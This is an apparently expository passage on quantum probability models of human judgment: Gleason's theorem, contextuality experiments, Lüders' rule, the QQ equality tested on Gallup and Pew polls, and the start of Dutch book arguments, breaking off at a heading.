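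Fox and Tversky (1998) found a similar pattern with bets. Participants judged probabilities and priced bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on a simulated economy. In the simulated economy, judged probabilities added up to nearly 100% when there were two possible outcomes, but to more than 100% when there were several. With several outcomes, the cash values people put on the separate bets also added up to more than the prize, although only one bet could win.

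Even when a question has only two answers, people's judgments of them don't always add up to 1. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues in which the sum was more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others.

### How quantum modellers can respond

Pothos and colleagues include unpacking among the findings that quantum models cover, with an explanation similar to the one for the conjunction fallacy. In the plane used earlier for the Linda task, "bank teller" alone has probability 0.03. If people first settle whether Linda is a feminist, they can reach "bank teller" through "feminist", with probability 0.31, or through "not a feminist", with probability 0.15. The unpacked hypothesis therefore has probability 0.46. Physicists call the difference between 0.46 and 0.03 interference.

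Interference requires incompatible questions, so it cannot explain the estimates about couples. "Two children" and "three children" are answers to one question, so their probabilities are additive in any single state. A modeller could say that thinking about each number of children puts people in a different state, but the model could then fit any ten estimates.

Random error is a more promising explanation. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate probabilities by counting remembered cases and sometimes misread a case. If they misread each case with probability d, their average estimate of a true probability p is d + (1 − 2d)p. The average estimates for the two answers to a yes/no question still add up to 1, but those for ten answers add up to 1 + 8d. A total of 1.99 requires d to be about 0.12. Such error also fits the trace formula, since it turns each yes/no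 question into an unsharp question with a fixed error rate, like the waiter's.

However, random misreading raises small probabilities the most. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, the overestimate was largest for couples with two children, the most common number, and people did not overestimate the share of childless couples. Unless people remember a very different population from the real one, random misreading explains the total overestimate but not how it varied with the number of children.

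A modeller could also apply the trace formula only to choices, where additivity is safe to assume. This would exclude one of the field's main examples, the Linda task, in which people judge how probable a statement is.

### What noncontextuality means for a person

Noncontextuality rules out only the influence of the other answers on offer. The weather, a story customers have just read or an earlier question can still affect their answers, since all of these can change the state.

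Unpacking the alternative is an influence of this kind. With the square-root supports, coffee has a judged probability of 0.47 against "not coffee". Against "tea or nothing", which is the same event, the support for the alternative rises to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the judged probability of coffee falls to 0.40.

Adding an option to a menu is different from changing the basis, which the café does when it asks the place question instead of the drink question. The rays for coffee, tea and "nothing" already fill the three-dimensional space, so the modeller needs a fourth dimension to add juice to the drink question. Customers who want juice must have given some answer to the old question. If they said "nothing", the old "nothing" is a plane that contains the new rays for "juice" and "nothing", and the coffee share must stay the same. If they said "coffee", the old "coffee" is a plane that contains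 the new rays for "juice" and "coffee", and the coffee share may fall. The coffee share cannot rise in either case, because a ray never has a higher probability than a plane that contains it. Economists call this property regularity, meaning that a new option never increases an old option's share.

People violate regularity. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the best-known case, the attraction effect, in 1982. In an invented example, 40 of 100 customers choose a large coffee over a cheaper small one. The café then adds another large coffee that costs more and tastes worse. Almost nobody orders it, but 50 customers now choose the good large coffee, which looks like a bargain by comparison. In the compromise effect, the café instead adds an enormous, very expensive coffee, and the large one gains customers because it is now in the middle. Similar effects occur in judged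 probabilities, including forecasts of college basketball rankings. How strong a hypothesis seems depends on which others people are considering.

The attraction effect contradicts noncontextuality most clearly when nobody chooses the added option. Its probability is then 0, so it doesn't matter which original answer covered it on the smaller menu. Noncontextuality requires the shares of the two original coffees to stay the same. A modeller can avoid this conclusion only by giving the large coffee a different projector on each menu, or by letting the menu change the customers' state.

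### The same question inside a conjunction

Pothos and colleagues used the Linda task to test whether "bank teller" is the same question next to "feminist" as it is alone. If it is a different question, people who rate "feminist and bank teller" above "bank teller" may not be making an error, and Pothos and colleagues argue that bets based on such ratings need not guarantee a loss.

They recruited 1,838 people in the United States and Britain through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid each $0.40 for about five minutes, and assigned them at random to six conditions. After reading a description of Linda, participants imagined 100 women who fit it exactly and used a slider to estimate how many were bank tellers. In the "individual" condition, they answered eight such questions, including two about feminists and bank tellers, on separate screens in random order. In the "conjunction" condition, one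 screen showed the questions about feminists, bank tellers, and women who are both, in that order.

Two more conditions did the same with Bill, a character from Tversky and Kahneman's work who is unimaginative and good at mathematics. The questions were whether he is an accountant and whether he plays jazz as a hobby. The last two conditions were about Julie, a 17-year-old with a black belt in karate who is waiting for a bus after dark. Participants in both conditions estimated how many women like Julie would be scared. Those in one condition also estimated how many would see a lost kitten, and those in the other estimated how many would see an out-of-control car about to crush them against the bus stop.

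Most estimates were low and a few were very high, so Pothos and colleagues compared logarithms. The table converts the average logarithms back into numbers out of 100. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Question | Compared conditions | Typical estimates | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Linda a bank teller? | alone, next to "feminist" | 9, 11 | 0.17 | 0.043 |
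| Does Bill play jazz? | alone, next to "accountant" | 5, 7 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Is Julie scared? | with the kitten, with the car | 15, 21 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

All three differences are in the direction Pothos and colleagues predicted, and each comes from different people, so the three together are unlikely to be due to chance. But the effects are small. With d = 0.17, a person from the conjunction condition gives a higher estimate than a person from the individual condition only about 55% of the time.

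Pothos and colleagues call the result suggestive, because a conclusive test would have to put both versions of a question to the same people, who might feel obliged to answer consistently. The result may also be an ordinary order effect, which would not count against Gleason's theorem. In the conjunction conditions, participants met "feminist" just before "bank teller", so the first question may have changed their state while the projector for "bank teller" stayed the same. In the plane described above, this change would raise the probability of "bank teller" from 0.03 to 0.46, though other angles give smaller increases.

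The size of the shift also matters for the conjunction fallacy. A change of meaning can excuse people who think that more women are "feminist bank tellers" than "bank tellers" only if their answer for the combination is no higher than the one they give for "bank teller" on the same screen. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the average estimate for feminist bank tellers was almost twice that for bank tellers. An increase from 9 to 11 would account for only a small part of that gap, although the two studies averaged the estimates differently.

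### Choices in pairs

The psychologists Ehtibar Dzhafarov, Víctor Cervantes and their co-workers have studied context effects with much larger shifts. They use "contextuality" in a narrower sense than physicists who write about Gleason's theorem. If an option's share changes with the question that accompanies it, they call this a direct influence. They speak of true contextuality only when direct influences cannot explain all the effects of context. But any direct influence on an answer with a fixed projector violates the theorem's assumption.

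According to Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, behavioural experiments never satisfy the condition that an answer has the same distribution in every context. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, cite an earlier experiment that shows such a direct influence of context. People chose between a tiger and a cat, and picked a suitable animal sound. When the sounds were growling and whinnying, 86% chose the tiger, compared with 23% when they were snorting and meowing.

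The Snow Queen experiment used Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tale. Each of 1,799 people chose one of two characters and one of two qualities, with instructions to match the story. The characters were either Gerda and the Troll or the Snow Queen and the old Finn woman, and the qualities were either "beautiful" and "unattractive" or "kind" and "evil". Each person saw one of the four resulting contexts. Among those who matched the story correctly, 84% chose the Snow Queen over the old Finn woman when the qualities were about beauty, and 63% did when they were about kindness. In the same group, 84% chose "kind" when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, but only 37% did when they were the Snow Queen and the old Finn woman.

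Basieva and colleagues ran six experiments of this type with 6,192 people, who all took part in every experiment but saw only one context in each. In "Meals", Alice wants to order one high-calorie course and one low-calorie course. The starter is soup (high) or salad (low), the main course a burger (high) or beans (low), and the dessert cake (high) or coffee (low). One context offers the starter and main course, another the main course and dessert, and the third the dessert and starter. The survey did not accept two high or two low courses.

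Soup's share was 35% in both of its contexts, and the burger's was 65% and 66%. But cake's share was 34% when it was paired with the main course and 65% when it was paired with the starter. With about 2,000 people in each context, chance would usually produce a difference of only a point or two.

Imagine that the same person faced all three menus without remembering the earlier ones. If the person always made the same choice for each course, at least two of the three courses would be both high or both low, and the menu with those two courses does not allow that. So everyone must choose differently for at least one course. Direct influences could explain all these changes if the shares shifted by 100 percentage points or more in total. In "Meals" they shifted by 32 points, so many people's changes must cancel out, with some switching from high to low and others from low to high. Basieva and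 colleagues' test for true contextuality is equivalent to checking whether the total is below 100 points.

| Experiment | What Alice wants | Largest shift for one option (points) | All shifts together (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | one high-calorie course, one low | 31 | 32 |
| Clothes | one plain item, one fancy | 20 | 28 |
| Presents | one expensive present, one cheap | 10 | 23 |
| Exercises | one hard exercise, one easy | 17 | 39 |
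| Directions | two similar directions on a walk | 24 | 62 |
| Coloured figures | two figures of similar colour | 46 | 149 |

Five of the six experiments are truly contextual. The Snow Queen experiment passes the test too, because its total for correct answers was 77 points.

True contextuality is fairly rare in other data. Basieva and colleagues report that many earlier experiments, including the surveys on question order, show only direct influences. *Contextuality and Noncontextuality in Human Choice Behavior* reports no true contextuality in an experiment where people had to detect two signals at once. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2018), in *True contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment*, did find it in individuals who judged visual stimuli many times in varying arrangements. *Measuring contextuality in investment preferences* extends the method to choices of stocks.

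"Meals" is evidence against quantum models if each course keeps one projector for "high", even though physicists have found true contextuality in quantum systems. Each pair of courses forms a single question, so the three projectors commute in pairs and share a basis. Every ray of that basis makes each course high or low, so at least two of the three courses match. But two matching courses never occur, so every ray would have probability 0, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1. No density operator could produce these choices, even if the shares had not shifted.

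An ordinary model can explain these answers. Basieva and colleagues suppose that each person has a preference in mind for each course, which makes eight possible combinations, and follows these preferences if Alice's instructions allow. Otherwise the person picks one of the allowed pairs by tossing a coin. This model fits "Meals" exactly, which is not surprising because it has seven adjustable numbers and only three observed shares to match. Basieva and colleagues stress that contextuality describes the data and does not compete with such explanations.

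### Can noncontextuality fail at all?

Modellers turned to quantum probability because context affects people's answers, but the theorem they cite for their probability rule assumes noncontextuality.

There is no contradiction if context changes the projectors or the state. Pothos and colleagues give an example of each. Peter has a pet fish called Bubbles. When his father asks how likely it is that Bubbles will have a heart attack, Peter thinks of the fish and finds it very unlikely. If his father instead asks how likely it is that Bubbles will go to the supermarket and have a heart attack, Peter realises that he means Grandad, whose nickname is also Bubbles. The words "heart attack" now belong to a different question, which needs a different projector. In the second example, a baby called Eve sleeps on her front with probability 0.9. Her parents are unlikely to find her on her back at 11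 o'clock unless they also check at 10, which wakes her and makes her move. The question at 11 is the same, but the earlier check has changed the state.

Both explanations are reasonable in these examples, because we can tell from the story what changed. But a modeller who infers the change from the data can explain any difference between contexts. If cake was more popular in one context than the other, the modeller can conclude that it had two projectors, or that the menu altered the state. With a separate basis or state for each question, the trace formula fits all possible shares, and noncontextuality becomes true by definition.

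This also weakens the theorem, because if every question has its own projectors, no ray belongs to two questions, and countless other probability rules are consistent, as in a plane. In "Meals", the modeller could treat each menu as a separate yes/no question, such as "soup and beans, or salad and burger?" The three questions would then have no answers in common, and three freely chosen probabilities would describe them completely, so Gleason's theorem would not help the modeller choose between probability rules.

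To make the assumption testable, modellers have to say which answers share a projector before they see the data. In the café, they could assign a single projector to "nothing" and then randomly ask each customer either the drink question or the place question. Random assignment makes the state of the two groups the same on average until they read the question. If the share answering "nothing" differs between the groups, either noncontextuality is false or the wording changed the state before anyone answered. Modellers who prefer the second explanation would need a rule for how the wording changes the state, and that rule would also have to predict the answers to other questions.

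Such a test needs many people. If 11% say "nothing" to the drink question, it takes about 730 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 16%, and about 4,100 to detect an increase to 13%. Even if the shares were equal, the question could have affected some people's answers, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Cervantes and Dzhafarov discuss such hidden influences in *Direct influences vs contextuality in human choices*. These influences don't affect whether Gleason's theorem applies, because the theorem concerns only the probabilities.

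The claim that a question has changed its projector is also testable if the projector depends only on the question and the state depends only on the story. "Bank teller" next to "feminist" must then have the same projector whether people have read about Linda or someone else. Suppose researchers use three versions of the question (alone, next to "feminist" and next to "insurance clerk") and three stories, with a new group of people for each combination. That gives nine shares. In a real plane, the model has eight adjustable numbers, which are two angles between the three rays and two numbers for the state after each of the three stories. This leaves one test of the model, and each further story adds another. Gleason's theorem does not cover a plane, so the experiment would test the trace formula directly.

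Finally, quantum modellers explain the shift in "bank teller" by its incompatibility with "feminist", and incompatible questions should produce order effects. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, used this link to derive tests of the main quantum models, then ran an experiment in which people answered the questions in different orders. The results did not agree with the models.

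## Does the theorem also fix the probabilities of successive answers?

Most of the findings that drew psychologists to quantum probability involve two answers in a row. Gleason's theorem covers only the probabilities of a person's answers in a given state and does not determine how an answer changes that state. For that, modellers use Lüders' rule, which replaces the state ρ with AρA/tr(ρA) after the answer A. In three or more dimensions, one further assumption is enough to derive this rule from the theorem.

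### From one answer to the next

Suppose a person in state ρ has just given the answer A. Every projector B now has a new probability, ν(B). Assume that the new probabilities meet Gleason's conditions, as the old ones did. Assume also that answers inside A keep their ratios. If a customer was as likely to want coffee as tea, for example, this should still be true after the customer has said "some drink". Since A itself now has probability 1, the ratios require

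ν(B) = tr(ρB)/tr(ρA)

for every answer B whose subspace lies within A's. Ordinary conditional probability follows the same formula.

By Gleason's theorem, ν comes from a density operator σ. Every ray perpendicular to A's subspace now has probability 0, so σ = AσA. For any unit vector x, only the projection Ax therefore matters:

xᵀσx = (Ax)ᵀσ(Ax) = (Ax)ᵀρ(Ax)/tr(ρA) = xᵀ(AρA)x/tr(ρA).

The middle step applies the ratio condition to the ray through Ax. Since the equation holds for every x, the new state σ must be AρA/tr(ρA).

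If the café's undecided customer, with state (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), answers "some drink", the state becomes (1, 1, 0)/√2. Coffee and tea then have probability 1/2 each, as the ratios require. The ray halfway between coffee and "nothing" lies outside the plane of drinks, so determining its probability takes the theorem as well as the ratios. That probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

The ratio condition must hold for every ray inside A, and people could easily violate it. Suppose customers who say "some drink" silently choose coffee or tea as they answer. Coffee and tea stay equally likely, but "here", which should have become certain, has a probability of only 1/2. John von Neumann's original account of measurement worked like this, and the physicist Gerhart Lüders proposed his rule in 1951 to replace it. A café could test part of the condition by asking one group "Coffee, tea or nothing?" and another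 group "A drink or nothing?" followed by "Coffee or tea?" The ratio of coffee to tea should be the same in both groups.

The derivation fails in two dimensions, where each answer is a single ray with no other rays inside it. The ratio condition then requires only that the answer just given has probability 1. If the rays for "hot" and "sweet" are 30° apart, someone who has just said "hot" could say "sweet" next with any probability from 0 to 1. The next section describes how economists have also derived Lüders' rule from assumptions about how people bet.

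### Linda in the plane

The Linda task is usually drawn in a plane, so calculating its probabilities requires assuming Lüders' rule and the trace formula separately. The size of the effect depends on the angles. In the earlier example, "bank teller" was ten times as likely by way of "feminist" as directly. With the state at 0°, "feminist" at 20° and "bank teller" at 80°, the direct probability is still cos² 80° = 0.03, but the probability by way of "feminist" is cos² 20° × cos² 60° = 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22, about seven times as much.

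*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* describes a version of the example from Busemeyer and Bruza's book, with "feminist" 9° from the state and "bank teller" 72° further on. The probability of "bank teller" is 0.024 directly and 0.093 by way of "feminist". Whether the fallacy appears also depends on the probability rule. Hall's cubic rule preserves it, as the fourth-power rule did in the earlier example, giving 0.09 directly and 0.32 by way of "feminist" when "feminist" is at 20°. But if every ray except the certain one and its perpendicular has probability 1/2, the direct probability is 0.5 and the indirect one 0.25, so the fallacy disappears. Requiring the model to reproduce the fallacy therefore excludes only some alternatives to the trace formula.

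In the reverse order, "bank teller" followed by "feminist" has probability 0.03 × 0.25, or less than 0.01, so the model requires that people think about feminism first. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore asked about feminism first in the experiment that contradicted the models. They argue that the test is fair because supporters of these models use them to explain order effects as well as the conjunction fallacy.

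In the plane, someone who has just decided that Linda is a bank teller will judge her a feminist with probability 0.25. The probability is the same if the two questions are reversed. This symmetry is a serious problem for simple models.

### A prediction without adjustable numbers

Researchers usually have to fit angles and states before they can test a quantum model. Wang and Busemeyer found a prediction that needs no fitting, which they called the QQ ("quantum question") equality. It concerns two yes/no questions with projectors A and B for "yes". The projectors for "no" are A′ = 1 − A and B′ = 1 − B, where 1 is the identity matrix.

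Under Lüders' rule and the trace formula, the probability of "yes" to A and then "yes" to B is

tr(ρA) × tr(AρAB)/tr(ρA) = tr(ρABA).

Similarly, the probability of "no" to both is tr(ρA′B′A′). Multiplying out A′B′A′ gives 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA, because AA = A. Hence

ABA + A′B′A′ = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

The right-hand side stays the same if A and B swap places. The probability that a person answers either yes to both questions or no to both is therefore the same in either order. This holds in every dimension and for every state, pure or mixed.

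In the café, let the questions be "Coffee or not?" and "Here or not?", and take the undecided customer again.

| Question asked first | Yes to both | No to both | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 |
| Here | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

The order doubles the chance of two yeses, but the chance of two noes falls by the same amount.

Two yes/no questions asked in both orders give six independent percentages, and the QQ equality imposes one relation on them. Wang and colleagues tested this relation on 70 national surveys and in the laboratory. The Pew Research Center ran 66 of the surveys between 2001 and 2011, and the other four were Gallup polls. In 26 of the Pew surveys, people were asked whether they approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the country. The equality held throughout, although many of the surveys showed clear order effects.

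A 1997 Gallup poll contains both the best-known success and a failure. One pair of questions asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. The other asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. About 500 people answered each pair in each order. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) gives the percentages after excluding people who had no opinion.

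| Order of questions | Yes to both (%) | No to both (%) | Same answer to both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 49.0 | 28.9 | 77.9 |
| Gore, Clinton | 56.3 | 21.3 | 77.5 |
| Rose, Jackson | 33.8 | 32.0 | 65.8 |
| Jackson, Rose | 41.6 | 39.4 | 81.0 |

For Clinton and Gore, question order changed the share of people who said yes to both questions and the share who said no to both by more than seven points each, but it changed the sum of the two shares by only 0.3 points. For Rose and Jackson, the sum changed by 15 points, far more than chance would produce.

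Wang and Busemeyer attributed the failure to the interviewers reminding people of each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The equality assumes that only the answer to the first question changes the state before the second. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi object that one could treat each reminder as part of its question, and that the equality should then hold. But it need not hold, because a question that conveys news changes the state whatever the person answers, which Lüders' rule does not allow. Still, every survey question conveys something, and Wang and Busemeyer offer no way to measure how much makes the equality inapplicable. Excluding this case would be more convincing if researchers had ruled it out before seeing the data.

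A single survey is also a weak test, because the median survey had about 370 people in each order and would usually miss a deviation of five points. The evidence for the equality comes from the many surveys that agree with it.

### Other rules that pass the test

In a plane, the QQ equality holds for any rule under which the probability of an answer depends only on its angle from the answer just given. The review *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still presents the equality as a "falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure".

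Let g(δ) be the probability of an answer at angle δ from the previous one. If "yes" about Clinton is at 0° and "yes" about Gore is at δ, the two "no" rays are at 90° and 90° + δ, so they are also δ apart. Whichever question comes first and whatever the person answers, the chance of the same answer to the second question is g(δ). So the share of people who answer alike is g(δ) in both orders, whatever the probability of the first answer.

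The trace formula fits the Clinton and Gore total of about 77.7% with an angle of 28°, and Hall's cubic rule fits it with an angle of 17°. The fourth-power rule and the smooth rule (1 + cos 6θ)/2 can fit it as well, so this total does not single out the trace formula. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi reach a similar conclusion from a formula for the deviation from the equality. The deviation is zero whenever both questions follow the same symmetric rule. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues note in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that the quantum formulas are only one way to produce the symmetry behind the equality.

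More dimensions don't change this much. Two yes/no questions amount to a set of planes with different angles, by Jordan's result. The chance of two equal answers is the average of g over these angles, weighted by the probability that the person's state lies in each plane. This average is the same in both question orders for any function g. Gleason's theorem could single out the squared cosine only with finer questions, which the surveys didn't include.

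An ordinary model can pass the test too. Suppose that everybody has a fixed opinion about each man, but a share r of people repeat their first answer when they hear the second question. Those who give the same answer twice are the repeaters and anyone else whose two opinions agree, and the size of neither group depends on the order of the questions. Order effects still occur because more people say "yes" about Gore than about Clinton. Repeating the first answer therefore gives Clinton more support than it gives Gore.

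This model fits the Gallup data if about a third of people repeat their first answer. In that case, 47% consider both men honest, 5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore and 20% neither. The model predicts that 49% say "yes" twice when Clinton comes first and 56% when Gore does, as Gallup found. Its predictions for people who give different answers are off by one or two points, which is within sampling error. Some pairs of questions make people's answers less alike instead of more alike, which the model would explain if some people gave the opposite of their first answer.

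The equality counts against some models. A classical model in which each answer can change the next in any way need not satisfy it, and the rules in a plane satisfy it only if both questions use the same rule. But the evidence favours a kind of symmetry between the two questions, and many rules besides the trace formula have it.

### Answers that are single rays

If each answer is a single ray, then under Lüders' rule the state after an answer does not depend on the state before it. The probability of the next answer depends only on the angle between the two rays, which produces the symmetry in the Linda example. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, used this law of reciprocity as a test. For two yes/no questions in a plane, four conditional probabilities must be equal: "yes" after "yes" and "no" after "no", in each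 order. The paper calls these conditions the Grand Reciprocity equations.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of those who gave the first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | Gore is honest | 92 |
| Clinton is not honest | Gore is not honest | 62 |
| Gore is honest | Clinton is honest | 74 |
| Gore is not honest | Clinton is not honest | 89 |

The data that almost perfectly satisfy the QQ equality clearly violate these equations. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared the four shares in pairs, with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, in the 70 surveys and two experiments that had supported the equality. On average, a data set failed 3.6 of the six comparisons. Only seven of the 72 passed all six, and none of those seven showed an order effect, so a classical model with fixed opinions could explain them. A model with one-ray answers was therefore wrong for 65 data sets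 and unnecessary for the other seven.

They also tested a model by Elio Conte and co-authors of how people see ambiguous figures. It was the only model they considered that requires one-ray answers. It failed one of the comparisons, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups had only 52 and 64 students.

The reciprocity equations hold for any rule in a plane that depends only on the angle, so their failure counts against all these rules equally. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues show that this failure also rules out mixed states, because an answer that is a single ray always leaves the same state behind. Contrary to their claim, the equations can fail for survey percentages when the angle between the questions differs from person to person, because people who say "yes" to the first question may tend to have different angles from those who say "no".

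For example, suppose that half the population sees the two questions as identical and says "yes" to the first with probability 0.9. For the other half, the questions are 45° apart and the probability of "yes" to the first is 0.1. Among people who say "yes" first, 95% say "yes" again, but among those who say "no" first, only 55% say "no" again. Each person follows the trace formula in a plane, but the population as a whole violates the equations while still satisfying the QQ equality.

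A model with several planes works like this population. Supporters of the quantum approach prefer such larger models, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept that they may fit the surveys, but want modellers to justify the extra dimensions. If an answer such as "Clinton is honest" is a plane, it should contain finer answers that are rays, and reciprocity must hold between the rays of different questions. Gleason's theorem also requires probabilities for these rays, so anyone who uses it to support a larger model should be able to name some of the finer answers. Researchers could then ask about them directly.

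### Asking the same question again

Under Lüders' rule, a person who has just said that Clinton is honest will certainly say so again if the interviewer repeats the question at once. But if the interviewer first asks about Gore, and the two questions are incompatible, the answer about Clinton becomes uncertain again. In a two-dimensional model with the angle of 28° that fits the Gallup poll, 35% of people would contradict their first answer about Clinton. Models with more dimensions can predict fewer contradictions, but they still predict some as long as the order effect remains.

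Khrennikov and colleagues consider this absurd for many questions. They call an answer replicable if people repeat it when asked the same question again, whether immediately or after another question. They proved that models that use projectors and Lüders' rule cannot produce both replicable answers and order effects.

After "yes" to A and "yes" to B, the state vector is a multiple of BAψ. If "yes" to A is now certain, projecting with A must leave this vector unchanged, so ABAψ = BAψ. If this is true for all states close to the starting state, then ABA = BA. The matrix ABA is symmetric, so BA must be symmetric too, and therefore BA = AB. The questions are then compatible, and their order can't matter.

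Khrennikov and colleagues also proved that, if people always repeat their answer when asked the same question twice in a row, the effects for that question must be projectors. So allowing unsharp questions does not avoid the first result.

Khrennikov and colleagues don't dispute that people may repeat an answer just because they remember it and don't want to contradict themselves. But they ask why the same kind of everyday explanation should not also cover order effects, which would make the quantum model unnecessary. They add that theories in which people draw a random preference each time have the same problem. These theories also predict that answers change, which is why experimenters who test them put other questions between repetitions.

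The argument depends on whether people repeat their answers, and in 2014 Khrennikov and colleagues knew of no systematic study of this. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* (2020) treats the Clinton and Gore poll as an example of replicability, but the poll asked each person each question only once. In *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I*, Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016) wrote that experiments had not yet clearly confirmed the effect.

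Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested it in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with 325 participants and 12 sets of issues for which earlier research had found order effects. Participants answered a question, then a question on another issue, and then the original question again. Busemeyer and Wang concluded that the results supported quantum theory. According to *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, some people changed their answer while others repeated it. Because people who are unsure may also waver, changed answers are strong evidence for incompatible questions only if they are more common after an intervening question than after an immediate repetition. Lüders' rule also cannot explain why some people repeated their answer.

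### Giving up Lüders' rule

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, responded by keeping the trace formula and changing the rule for how the state updates after an answer. A quantum instrument specifies the probability of each answer and the state that follows it. Lüders' rule is one instrument, but many others give the same probabilities for the first answer and leave a different state. With suitable instruments, they obtained order effects and replicable answers in one model. They later added the QQ equality, as *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports.

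In these models, two questions can show order effects even when their projectors commute. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) describes a pair of such compatible questions whose order effects come entirely from how the answers change the state.

The model in which some people repeat their first answer illustrates this. Each of the four combinations of opinions about Clinton and Gore has its own ray, perpendicular to the others. After people answer about Clinton, a share r of those who have not yet answered about Gore change their opinion of Gore to match. If people never revise an opinion they have stated, they will repeat it after any number of other questions. Keeping track of the stated opinions takes four rays for each combination, or 16 in all. All of them belong to one basis, so the model is classical. *Quantum-like Cognition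 in Process Theories* makes the same point about Ozawa and Khrennikov's work, which showed that simple classical models in which an answer's effect is not random can produce all these findings together.

This solution gives up the assumption that led from Gleason's theorem to Lüders' rule. In the fitted model, among people who consider Clinton honest, nine also consider Gore honest for every one who does not. After they say "yes" about Clinton, the ratio is about 14 to one. Lüders' rule fails because it requires the ratios between answers inside "Clinton is honest" to stay the same.

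It also removes the reason for using the theorem, because all the questions now share a basis, as in the model of the Ellsberg urn. The order effects depend on how the modeller lets each answer change the state, which neither the theorem nor the trace formula determines. The QQ equality no longer follows automatically, so the modeller has to choose an instrument that satisfies it.

### Rules that average out to the trace formula

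Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi also give up part of the usual theory, but they change the probability rule. In *The unreasonable success of quantum probability I* (2014), they ask why one formula should describe groups of people who decide in different ways. They answer that individuals follow many different rules and the trace formula describes the average.

In their model for a question with two answers, an elastic band connects the opposite points of the Bloch sphere that stand for "no" and "yes". The point for the state drops perpendicularly onto the band and sticks to it. The band then breaks at a random place, and the piece holding the state pulls it to one end, which becomes the person's answer. If the band runs from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes" and the state lands at x, the answer is "yes" whenever the break is below x. A band that is equally likely to break anywhere gives "yes" a probability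 of ½(1 + x), which is the trace formula. A band that can break only at its centre gives the hemisphere rule, and other bands give other rules.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi proved that the average over all conceivable bands behaves like a uniform band. In *The GTR-model* (2015), they therefore describe the trace formula as a first approximation to a more general theory. This may explain why the formula works for single questions, even in a plane, where Gleason's theorem gives no reason for it to. However, the people in a survey may share habits that favour some bands over others, so their average need not match the average over all conceivable ways of choosing.

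A population can follow the trace formula for every question asked on its own and still violate the QQ equality, because the same person answers both questions in a sequence. Suppose that each person's band always breaks at the same place, and that these places are spread evenly over the population. Put "yes" about Clinton at 0° in the plane, "yes" about Gore at 30° and the state at 45°. The percentages for whichever question comes first follow the trace formula exactly, with 50% "yes" for Clinton and 93% for Gore. But if Clinton comes first, everybody gives the same answer to both questions, and if Gore comes first, only 82% do. The trace formula with Lüders' rule predicts 75% in both orders.

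Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi reproduced the Gallup data exactly with bands that can break only in a certain section. In one solution, the band for Clinton can break between −0.42 and 0.58 and the band for Gore between −0.76 and 0.42. The exact fit is little evidence for the model, since the model has seven adjustable numbers and the poll supplies only six independent ones. The model can also produce replicable answers, but only with another rule that makes a band unbreakable wherever a break would contradict an earlier answer.

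In Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi's solution, the deviation from the QQ equality is the difference between two terms, one for how much of each band can break and one for how lopsided the bands are. For Clinton and Gore the terms are 0.047 and 0.051, which nearly cancel. For Rose and Jackson they are 0.082 and −0.069, which gives a deviation of 0.15. They conclude that Clinton and Gore satisfied the equality almost by chance. Chance might explain one poll, but it does not plausibly explain 70 surveys. Their model needs a reason for the two terms to cancel so often, whereas the equality follows from Lüders' rule, and also from the simpler assumption that some people repeat their first answer.

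## Must a rational person follow the trace formula?

People's answers often break the theorem's assumptions, but the trace formula could still describe how people ought to judge probabilities. The Dutch book argument is used to justify ordinary probability as a standard of this kind, and several authors have tried to extend it to quantum probability.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose a waiter thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the next customer orders coffee. He prices a ticket on tea at 50 cents and one on "nothing" at 20 cents, and he will buy or sell at these prices. A bookie sells him all three for $1.20. Exactly one pays, so the waiter loses 20 cents whatever the customer orders. If his prices added up to less than $1, the bookie would buy the tickets from him instead.

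No such trick works against prices that are never negative and add up to $1. The waiter's average gain over the possible answers, weighted by his prices, is always zero, so he can't lose on every answer. To avoid a sure loss on similar bets, he must also set the price of "some drink" equal to the price of coffee plus that of tea, provided that one question settles all three tickets. *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities* derives the rules of ordinary probability from consistent betting alone.

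A waiter whose prices follow the trace formula is therefore safe, because the formula gives ordinary probabilities within each question. But a waiter who follows the Equal rule or the fourth-power rule is just as safe. An argument that only the trace formula is rational must also connect the prices of answers to different questions.

### Pitowsky's gamble

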